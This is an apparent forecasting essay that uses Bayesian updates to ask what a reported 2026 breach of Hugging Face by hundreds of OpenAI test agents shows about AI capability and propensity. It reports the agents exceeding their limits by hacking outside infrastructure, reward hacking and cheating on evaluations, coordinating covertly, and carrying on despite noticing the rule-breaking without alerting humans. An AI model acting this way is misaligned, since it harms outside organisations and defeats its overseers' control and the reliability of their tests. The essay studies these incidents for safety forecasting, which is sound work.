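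The forecaster with a = 1 doubles the rate from 0.33 to 0.67. That is only a third above the original 0.50, because the quiet year had already lowered the rate. Someone who forgot to lower it would double 0.50 to 1.0, which is 50% too high. Doubling the rate less than doubles the chance of another incident, since some of the extra incidents fall in years that would have had one anyway. The two forecasters end with similar probabilities, 44% and 41%, although one reacted far more strongly than the other.

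Choosing a is the hard part. There were no publicly recorded break-ins without a human attacker before July 2026, which is a reason to choose a low value. But agents had already deleted many databases, which is some evidence of how they treat limits. If a forecaster counts each of thirty deletions as a tenth of a break-in, then a = 3, and the first break-in raises the expected rate by a third. Another forecaster could reasonably count each as a hundredth. No data settle this, so it is worth running the calculation with two or three values of a to see whether the choice matters.

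People inside OpenAI should have used a higher value of a than outsiders did. An unnamed OpenAI staffer quoted by thezvi said, "Internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." For that staffer, the breach was another case, and a bad one, in a series the public couldn't see. Outsiders had less to go on, so they weren't wrong to move their probabilities further on the same news.

Years are also a poor measure of opportunity when people are giving agents more work all the time. It is better to define three quantities:

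- r, the number of incidents per unit of agent use
- u, the amount of use, with this year's use as 1
- d, the share of incidents that become public

The expected number of publicly known incidents in a year is r × u × d. If agent use triples next year, the forecaster in the table who expects 0.67 known incidents per year after the breach would expect 2. Without the breach, the same growth would have raised the forecast from 0.33 to 1. A forecaster who attributes the whole sixfold rise from 0.33 to 2 to the breach overstates its effect by a factor of three, because the breach only doubled the forecast.

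Reporting can change faster than use, as it did when the breach prompted Anthropic to review its old test runs. Anthropic found three cases, and in *Fragments* the software writer Fowler (2026) expressed a "complete lack of surprise" at them. If d rose from 25% to 75% while use tripled, the forecaster should expect 6 known incidents next year, nine times as many as if neither had changed, even with agents no more likely to misbehave on any given task. The 25% is made up, because nobody knows the real figure. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that other major incidents of this kind may have happened without becoming public. If so, r is higher than the public record implies.

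The gamma calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but Anthropic's three cases shared one cause, a misconfigured test environment. A forecaster with a = 1 who counts the breach and these cases as four separate events multiplies the original rate by five, before adjusting for the time that passed. Counting the three cases as one event gives a factor of three. The right factor is presumably between three and five. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as one incident because they weren't independent either.

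### A mild first incident

How far an incident should move a forecast depends on its details as well as on whether it happened. In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen lists three updates a person might make after the breach. It came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, which is a reason for more worry. A Chinese model seemed to have done well in defence, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed, which are both reasons for less worry. Cowen thought people were ignoring the lack of harm.

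In his post, Cowen calls the net effect of the three updates "indeterminate" and complains that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring ones. Readers have sometimes taken him to be saying that the breach was good news, but his claim is milder.

Alexander replied to both points in Astral Codex Ten's roundup. He said the point about defence rested on a misunderstanding, because the attack had succeeded and Hugging Face used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the logs afterwards. On the lack of harm, he noted that a cancer may first show itself as a mild cough, that the first bomb to fall on Pearl Harbor might have hit an empty part of a ship, and that the first cloud of a hurricane brings light rain. In each case the danger has turned out to be real, and people already know from other sources how bad it can get.

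Suppose 99% of agent incidents are mild under a reassuring hypothesis and 90% are mild under a worrying one. One mild incident then favours the reassuring hypothesis by a ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who thought the two equally likely would now give the reassuring hypothesis a 52% probability. Cowen is right about the direction of the change, and on these numbers Alexander is right that it is tiny. Ten independent mild incidents would raise the probability to 72%. A single severe incident would favour the worrying hypothesis by a ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10, enough to cancel the effect of about 24 mild ones.

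The effect Cowen calls "indeterminate" can also be calculated once the numbers are specified. The relevant quantity is the expected rate of severe incidents, which is the rate of all incidents multiplied by the share that are severe. This treats the two as independent, which may be wrong. The evenly split forecaster initially expected 5.5% of incidents to be severe, and one mild case lowers that to 5.3%. For a forecaster with a = 1, the same case doubles the expected rate of all incidents, so the expected rate of severe incidents rises by a factor of 1.92. With a = 4, it rises by a factor of 1.20. Only a forecaster with a above about 25, who already had a great deal of evidence that agents cause such incidents, should become less worried.

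The result depends on the share of severe incidents that the worrying hypothesis predicted. Suppose it predicted that half of all agent incidents would be severe. A mild one then favours the reassuring hypothesis by almost 2 to 1, and the expected share of severe incidents drops from 25.5% to 17.4%. The forecaster with a = 4 then expects about 15% fewer severe incidents than before, though the one with a = 1 still expects more. So Cowen's point applies strongly to anyone who had predicted that the first rogue agent would do terrible damage.

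A mild incident is not evidence against the view that damage will start small and grow as agents improve, which is what the cancer and hurricane analogies describe. On that view, early incidents would also be mild 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it can become unfalsifiable, like the charge in Spee's witch trial, if every mild incident counts as an early one. People who hold it need to say when they expect severe incidents to begin.

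In August, Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026) invited worried people to say how the extra cybersecurity costs of AI break-ins could be measured in two or three years, to estimate those costs now, and to list the assets they have bet against. Cowen expects some costs, but low enough for society to "muddle through", though the post gives no figure. Asking for an estimate is a good idea, because without one neither side can say which forecast a mild incident counts against. Asking about bets is a worse test, because a person who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe expects a bet against the stock market to lose money most of the time, and may have no use for the winnings if it pays off. Break-in costs would also be weak evidence about whether agents might one day take control of an AI company, since a takeover could begin with an intrusion that cost almost nothing.

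### When a forecaster should barely move

Several people said the breach had not surprised them. A week after OpenAI's admission, Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, published a commentary titled *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). Alexander found it hard to understand how anyone who had read the literature on AI risk could have updated at all.

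Bayes' rule sets a limit on how far such people can move. The new probability of a hypothesis can't exceed the old one divided by the probability they had given the event:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If a forecaster believes short timelines are 30% likely and had given the incident a 90% chance of happening, the incident can raise that 30% to at most 33%. If they had given it a 50% chance, it can raise it to at most 60%, and if they had given it 30% or less, it could raise it as high as 100%. A forecaster who expected the event should therefore change their forecast very little, whatever the event was.

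However, the expectation has to come with a date, because "a matter of time" is compatible with both 2026 and 2036. Someone who was sure that an agent would eventually break into another company, but gave it only a 20% chance of happening before August 2026, has learned that it came early. For them P(E) is 20%, so the ceiling doesn't keep the update small. The forecaster also has to have held the expectation before the event. Toner's headline and Alexander's comments all came afterward, so they can't settle whether anyone did.

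Someone who expected a serious incident can still be surprised by the details of this one. Ajeya Cotra already took AI risk very seriously, but she wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the event was far more severe than she had expected, both in what the agents were after and in what they managed to do. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though that impression can't be put into Bayes' rule as it stands.

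The odds should be multiplied by two likelihood ratios, one for the fact that an incident happened and another for its details, given that it happened. Someone who expected a break-in might start with a 40% belief that agents in general are prone to cooperate in breaking rules. For that person, the ratio for the break-in itself might be 1.05, and the ratio for hundreds of separately launched agents joining in might be 1.5. Their product is about 1.58, which raises the belief to 51%. Alexander's comments about priced-in facts came before the August reports, so they apply only to the 1.05. But any long investigation will turn up strange details, and a detail deserves a ratio above 1 only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

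Alexander's earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten allowed for cases like this. It lists some exceptions to the advice against learning from dramatic events, including events that expose a flaw in one's model and events one had thought almost impossible. A reader went further and argued that most people have no model of most risks, or only a vague sense that scientists are too clever to be so careless, and that for them a dramatic event can justify a very large update. Many people who heard about the Hugging Face breach had presumably never considered whether an AI system might attack a company without being told to. They were right to update a lot, but an expert who updated as much on the news alone would have been admitting that their earlier forecast was poor.

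## What an incident shows about capability

A forecaster can learn about capability from an incident by listing the skills the agents showed and updating only on what testers had not already shown such models could do. Finding a software flaw that nobody knew about, for example, is a skill that testers can measure elsewhere. The list should leave out damage, such as the number of servers the agents reached at Hugging Face, because that depended partly on the company's defences.

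The comparison needs a cut-off date, which for an outsider is the day before the news broke (15 July 2026 for the breach). The breach seemed to show that agents could find unknown vulnerabilities, work for days without supervision and coordinate with one another. Testers had published something relevant to each of these abilities before the cut-off, so anyone who skips the comparison will count the agents' hacking skill twice.

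### What testers had published by 15 July

The fullest source is the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report OpenAI published on 9 July. It includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, with the earlier GPT-5.5.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
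|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| AISI, Doing Life | Reach step 21 of 23 on a network with extra defences | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack with many stages | About 25% | 28% |
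| Irregular, Evasion | Avoid detection by security tools | 54% | 56% |

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about the breach was new, but makes an exception for the previously unknown vulnerabilities. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had already found several such flaws in real products, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. One let a user with read-only access to a widely used database run commands on its server. Irregular estimated that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced specialist several days. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, so the skill was at least one model generation old.

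The tests had not shown a complete intrusion into a live company. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks if it already had access and someone told it to attack. At Hugging Face, the agents found their own way into a company with a working security team. Human attackers had already used AI to break into real organisations. The August essay describes a hacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, with AI doing about three quarters of the work. The breach showed that agents could also complete such an intrusion with no person choosing the steps.

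It was less surprising that the agents worked for days, because GPT-5.6 Sol had kept up vulnerability research for several days in one of OpenAI's own tests, though with supervision and redirection. The length of a run is also different from a time horizon, METR's measure of how hard a task a model can manage. A model has a time horizon of ten hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model takes. Running for four days therefore does not show that the agents had a four-day time horizon. On 26 June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

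METR did not consider its 11.3-hour estimate robust, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating as failure. If it had counted the cheats as successes, the estimate would have risen above 270 hours, well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Marking cheats as failures makes sense for measuring useful work, but it leaves out a skill the agents relied on in the July breach, getting around the limits of a test. The breach was therefore more informative to someone who took 11.3 hours as the most the model could do than to someone who had read METR's explanation.

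People familiar with the attack told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. OpenAI said in its August technical report that agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. That leaves defenders only hours to respond. But hundreds of agents were working at once, which adds up to thousands of agent-hours, so the figures don't show that one agent works faster than one skilled hacker.

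The agents' coordination differed most from what testers had published. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could coordinate helper agents on a long scientific task, while Irregular found it weak at orchestrating attacks. Neither result suggested that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, agents set up automated tripwires that sent the group information about the scoring system after those agents had stopped running.

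The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents got in the way of one another's work, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain. Their scores did not improve.

### Allowing for the conditions of the breach

One success shows that something is possible but not how often it works. Even AISI's 7 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The success rate for the breach can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. If each of 700 agents had independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way into Hugging Face, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 50%. With a 1% chance each, a break-in would have been almost certain. The agents weren't independent, because they shared what they found, but the breach is still compatible with a very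 low success rate per agent.

This hardly matters for an attacker, since one way in is enough and the other agents can then use it. It matters much more for the Automated Coder, because a company that gives up its human engineers needs coding AI that works nearly every time.

OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its public products have. That limits what the breach shows about the danger from those products, but the breach still shows real skill. Irregular also tested without the safeguards, so its results can fairly be compared with the breach.

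Computing effort is a more important difference. OpenAI let some agents reason at far greater length than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board, so a customer in July could not simply have repeated the attack. But the computing effort a skill requires can fall quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company's next model, Astra, exploited recent browser flaws much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text.

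### What the unreleased model adds

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach fits its system card fairly well. One of its agents repeated an exploit that others had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its attempts to go further. Most of the surprise therefore comes from the internal research model, which had no published evaluation.

OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June. The model that carried out most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so further training may explain much of its extra skill. If so, capability can rise quite a lot between public releases, and a forecaster who follows only system cards will learn of the increase late.

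The incident also allows a rough estimate of how far public access to a capability lags behind OpenAI's own. The research model was taking part in evaluations by late June, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If Astra was at least as capable as the research model, the public got access to that level of capability about ten weeks after OpenAI had it. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two models. It also delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards, so the usual gap may be shorter.

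A forecaster who had assumed that internal models were one month ahead of public ones should now place the frontier about six weeks further along. Someone who had already assumed three months has no reason to change their estimate. This is a one-off correction to the forecast's starting point, and it doesn't show that progress is getting faster.

It was public knowledge in July that companies had stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Before GPT-5.6's general release, thezvi judged in *GPT-5.6*, based on OpenAI's preview system card, that Sol had not yet matched Mythos.

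### The dispute over OpenAI's "critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out two ways for a model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a critical model while it is still in development, even if nobody plans to release it.

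Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported for Fortune on 25 July that several safety advocates thought the models in the breach had crossed this line. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the criteria, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he thought this could be disputed, because the phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws, such as ones that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

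OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review and would publish a technical report. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "high", one level below critical. On 1 September it named Astra as the first model it had rated critical and said that Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had therefore not rated the research model critical, though neither post explains why.

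The critics have a weak case under the exploit criterion, because it requires "many" systems and the agents broke into only a few. Their case is stronger under the attack criterion, because the agents devised and carried out the attack themselves, and nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as able to attack "hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's wording. OpenAI could reply that the framework rates a single model, while this attack took hundreds of agents and began with credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

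The evidence OpenAI published to justify its ratings is mostly about exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to build a working exploit of critical severity against hardened software. Astra built one that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra is clearly ahead on that measure, but the comparison doesn't show whether the research model met the attack criterion.

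A capability forecast should rest on what the agents did, which is the same whatever rating OpenAI gave the model. The rating matters for a question about when OpenAI will declare a model critical. Someone who predicted a declaration by the end of July was wrong under the resolution criteria, even if the critics are right about the model.

### From intrusion to AI research

Many timelines depend on when AI can automate AI research, because faster research would bring later milestones forward. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well skill at breaking into systems predicts skill at research.

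Before the breach, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "high" in cybersecurity but below "high" in AI self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. In another test, it had five hours to improve a small open model and often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, though its judgment relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

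The model was stronger on well-defined engineering. OpenAI found that it was strong at writing and speeding up low-level code for the company's own hardware. It also did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at training a small language model to a target score as fast as possible on one graphics processor. OpenAI noted that this small test did not show that the model could design and run training at the frontier.

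It was worse at designing research. On the five-hour test, it did not reliably plan and carry out a full training recipe across different models and goals. The distinction between engineering and research design matters for timelines because the Automated Coder milestone is about engineering. An incident that shows strong engineering could reasonably bring forward the forecast date for that milestone while barely changing the date for fully automated research.

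These results describe GPT-5.6 Sol as of 9 July. They can't show what newer models can do, including Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks later.

The model may have rated higher at hacking than at research partly because hacking gives faster and clearer feedback. An agent trying to break into a server usually finds out within minutes whether an attempt worked. Testing a research idea may take days of training runs, and someone then has to judge whether the result means anything. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble judging results in OpenAI's hacking tests, where it searched widely for flaws but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work. The agents in the breach ran many experiments on the scorer but still acted for days on a false belief about how it worked.

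The way the agents coordinated is a reason to expect more carry-over to research. They divided up their work, built shared tools and gave up their own chances of success to get information for the group. A company could use the same habits in research, where many ideas can be tested in parallel. If poor coordination had been limiting agents, the breach is stronger evidence about research ability than its hacking content suggests. The system card doesn't rule this out, because its tests did not cover the research model that led the attack.

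### How much to shorten a timeline

For a forecaster who extrapolates a trend, the size of the update can be written as:

months earlier = D × log₂(k) × s

- D is the time that AI takes to double the length of task it can complete. AISI's report gives 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.
- k is the factor by which the incident raises the forecaster's estimate of what current systems can do, after subtracting what evaluations had already shown.
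- s is the share of that surprise that carries over from hacking to the milestone.

If an incident shows that agents can handle tasks twice as long as the forecaster thought, agents are one doubling, or 4.2 months, ahead of the forecast. If only a quarter of that lead carries over to AI research, the research milestone moves about one month earlier. The values of k and s below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

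| Forecaster's position before the breach | k | s | Milestone moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read the evaluations and expects little carry-over | 1.25 | 0.25 | About 10 days |
| Had read the evaluations and thinks coordination will help research | 1.5 | 0.5 | About 5 weeks |
| Had not followed the evaluations and expects little carry-over | 4 | 0.25 | About 2 months |
| Had not followed the evaluations and expects a lot of carry-over | 4 | 0.5 | About 4 months |

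Any correction for unreleased models should be included in k, so the six weeks calculated earlier should not be added separately. The breach then shifts a well-informed forecaster's timeline by anywhere from a week or two to a couple of months. A much larger shift would require either a value of k that is hard to justify given the results published by 15 July, or evidence other than the breach.

The breach also slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models, and the largest planned training run of that kind did not restart until 28 August. A timeline without policy delay assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so it should leave the pause out. A forecast of when the milestone will actually arrive should include the delay, which could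 outweigh an update of only ten days.

An incident should shorten a capability timeline if agents did something that models had failed at or never demonstrated in evaluations, and if the forecast milestone depends on the same skill. The case is stronger if a single agent can do it repeatedly at ordinary cost. A better-known victim or a larger theft would not strengthen the case by itself. An update of more than a few months would be reasonable if, for instance, agents inside a company had run a long series of experiments, noticed that their first theory was wrong, and developed a training method that the company's researchers wanted to keep.

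## What an incident shows about propensity

How much the Hugging Face breach should raise an estimate of propensity depends on why the agents attacked. If a badly designed test caused the attack, a forecaster has little reason to expect the same from agents doing ordinary work. If the cause was how every leading company trains its models, the estimate should rise for all of those companies' models.

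### Five explanations of the breach

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the agent had simply pursued its task. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, did not accuse the model of malicious goals either, but he said in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

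David Spies blamed the benchmark, ExploitGym, in an argument that Astral Codex Ten quoted in July. ExploitGym gives a model a known software flaw and tests whether the model can use it to attack a target. Many targets have other weaknesses too. The designers left those in and added an AI judge to reject any solution that used one of them instead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worried that training on tasks with similar faults would teach models that hacking succeeds where honest work fails.

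Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. If so, the breach could not show that such training fails. He wasn't sure the training would have prevented the attack, because released models often cheat too.

Fiora Starlight thought that OpenAI in particular keeps adding training tasks and optimisation pressure until a model's surface behaviour looks right, while neglecting its underlying values. Starlight pointed to trouble with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, and argued that Anthropic had done better, though not perfectly.

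The last explanation is that the tendency is general. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and models learn to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that "no lab has a robust solution", according to Platformer. The same article reports that the UK's AISI tested a range of models and found that every one tried to cheat at least some of the time.

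The explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Main cause | Other companies' models | Deployed models | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents pursued their task | Attack outsiders only when a task seems to call for it | Behave well if instructions state the limits | Become rare once instructions are clearer |
| The benchmark was flawed | Do the same on ExploitGym and similar tests | Rarely do it, because few customers set impossible tasks | Fall once developers repair the tests |
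| Some models had no alignment training | Do it only as unfinished prototypes | Rarely do it | Mostly involve internal research models |
| OpenAI's training methods were at fault | Do it much less than OpenAI's | Do it in OpenAI's products | Happen mostly at OpenAI |
| The tendency is general | Do it at every leading company | Do it under every brand, less often where safeguards work | Continue at several companies and on varied tasks |

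Several causes can combine. For example, an impossible task might lead to a breach only if the model's training had rewarded cheating. For the arithmetic to work, each explanation has to be a claim about the main cause, the one whose removal would have done most to prevent the breach.

### Updating on July and then on August

Suppose a forecaster starts by giving each explanation a 20% chance, then estimates how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

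| Main cause | Start | Likelihood of July facts | After July | Likelihood of August findings | Likelihood of other companies' cases | After everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents pursued their task | 20% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The benchmark was flawed | 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Some models had no alignment training | 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| OpenAI's training methods were at fault | 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
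| The tendency is general | 20% | 0.3 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.8 | 45% |

The July facts are those public by 29 July, the day before Anthropic disclosed its own cases. Woodward's explanation gets a likelihood of only 0.2 because the benchmark told the models to use the intended method, and an agent that just did as it was asked would probably have obeyed. The general explanation gets 0.3 because if every company's models behaved like this, another case might have surfaced by then. It stays as high as 0.3 because companies might not have looked. Each figure in the "After July" column is the starting probability times the likelihood, divided by 0.40, the sum of the five products.

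The August reports further weakened Woodward's explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". One agent withdrew because it judged the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some also gave up their own chance of passing the test to help other agents, which is hard to explain if each was only pursuing its assigned task.

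The evidence also counts against Shlegeris's suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Almost all the rest ran on the internal research model, and Wijk and colleagues understood that this was not a "helpful-only" model, one that a developer trains to comply without refusing. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the internal model, so its alignment training may still have been limited, which is why the table gives 0.1 rather than a number closer to zero.

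The evidence on Spies's explanation is mixed. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, according to OpenAI. Those tasks are 22% of the benchmark, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, works out what this means for a single task. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

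(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of the July criticism was wrong. Alexander had supposed that the agents had to guess which flaw to use, but the instructions named it. The agents also feared a judge that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Similar behaviour had also appeared in training, outside ExploitGym. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through an internal service to reach the internet.

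OpenAI's account of its own training fits Starlight's explanation well. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow, so it took control of the machine to change the time directly. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the internal model. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) discusses an earlier OpenAI model, also trained for persistence, that treated the limits of its test environment as one more obstacle.

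But the general explanation predicts almost the same findings, because under it any company training models this way would get these results. Evidence from inside one company can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the forecaster had only the August reports, Starlight's explanation would lead at 41%, and the general one would be at 23%.

Bouke's list of incidents includes models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The closest parallel to the breach came from AISI's cybersecurity tests in July. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos. A mistake in the prompt led agents to believe their task had no solution, and several of them acted against real people and organisations. So giving a group of agents an apparently impossible task led to trouble with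 a model that OpenAI had not trained.

There are two reasons not to put the general explanation above 45%. Three of the cases at other companies, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark, happened in evaluations by the same firm, Irregular, so they are partly evidence about that firm's test environments. Some of the models also behaved better than OpenAI's. Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, and an Anthropic research model abandoned an attack after recognising that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its exercise. If the probability of these cases under Starlight's explanation were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the general explanation would fall to 38% and Starlight's would rise to 33%.

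OpenAI also appears on the list more often than anyone else, but it has published the most about its failures. A forecaster who counted its entries as evidence for Starlight would be penalising OpenAI for disclosure.

### Why a rate needs a denominator

None of this shows how often agents do such things. Propensity is the number of times an agent misbehaved divided by the number of runs in which it had the chance. The Hugging Face breach has several plausible denominators. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands of agents, so the table assumes 30,000, spread evenly over the tasks.

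| Agents that had the chance | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the tests | 30,000 (assumed) | 2% |
| Agents with a task no model has solved | 6,600 (assumed) | 11%, if all the attackers came from this group |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents active on the board as the attack took off | 533 | Over 90% |

The 2% and the 90% are both fair descriptions of the same event. The 2% is closer to the chance that an agent on this test would end up attacking an outside company, while the 90% describes agents that had already found a group of others doing it. Someone could therefore quote the 90% to scare people or the 2% to reassure them.

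Those agents were also not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. We can't determine from the breach alone whether the group corrupted its members or the agents most willing to cheat were the ones that found the board.

The same problem prevents a direct comparison of the two models' propensities. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts of 1,074 agents that had used the board while running on the internal model, and 122 that had used it while running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly ninefold difference could mean that the internal model was more prone to join, but the two models would have been equally prone if OpenAI had launched nine times as many agents on the internal model.

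How agents behave also depends on the conditions they run under. OpenAI plotted participation in the message board against the amount of reasoning it allowed each agent, and Bouke reads the graph as rising from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public coding product.

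That is good news for customers, but a low rate can still produce many incidents. Even if the 2% in the table fell a hundredfold, to 0.02%, customers' agents that met a comparable obstacle a million times in a year would attack something outside their task about 200 times. A forecaster also shouldn't assume that a rate from a hacking test holds for office work.

### What 22 incidents can and cannot tell us

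Bouke's audit is the most systematic attempt so far to infer propensity from incident reports. It covers 22 incidents made public between January 2025 and 26 September 2026, each with a primary source such as a developer's own report. In 13 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked a human. In five, the reports do not record whether the agent tried to stop. The other four include the Gemini and Anthropic cases in which a model broke off an attack.

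In another of those four, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command. It tried seven more times. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have counted it among the agents that refused to stop.

Bouke included an event only if an agent had produced or attempted something outside its limits. An agent that met an obstacle and asked for help instead would usually have generated no report. The 13 cases could have come from 30 encounters with an obstacle or from 30 million, so 13 out of 22 doesn't mean an agent has a 59% chance of carrying on when it meets one.

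Incident reports also mix the agent's behaviour with the quality of the barriers around it. Bouke separates them with a simple formula for each attempt that an agent makes:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, and e is the chance that both happen. An agent that tries 10% of the time behind a barrier that fails 10% of the time has an e of 1%. So does an agent that tries 2% of the time behind a barrier that fails half the time. The two would cause incidents at the same rate, even though the first is five times as prone to misbehave. In 20 of the 22 cases the environment let the action through, and 19 involved an open route to the internet from a place that was supposed to have none. The reports rarely include blocked attempts, so we can't calculate a from them.

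The formula also extends to agents that keep trying. Let g be the chance, on each attempt, that the agent stops safely. If the task is impossible, nobody intervenes, and the agent can continue indefinitely, the probability that it eventually exceeds its limits is e / (e + g). With e and g both at 1%, that probability is 50%. If g rises to 9%, it drops to 10%, even though the agent is just as likely to exceed its limits on each attempt.

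Some evidence suggests that agents cheat much less when they have a way to stop. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when the testers let it flag a task for a human. That result counts against the idea that the model wants to cheat for its own sake and gives some support to people who blame impossible tasks.

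The audit also has weaknesses. A second reader coded the same 22 incidents without seeing the first set of answers. The two readers agreed in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether the task was possible. Most disagreements on the second question came from reports that lacked that information.

### Experiments that count every run

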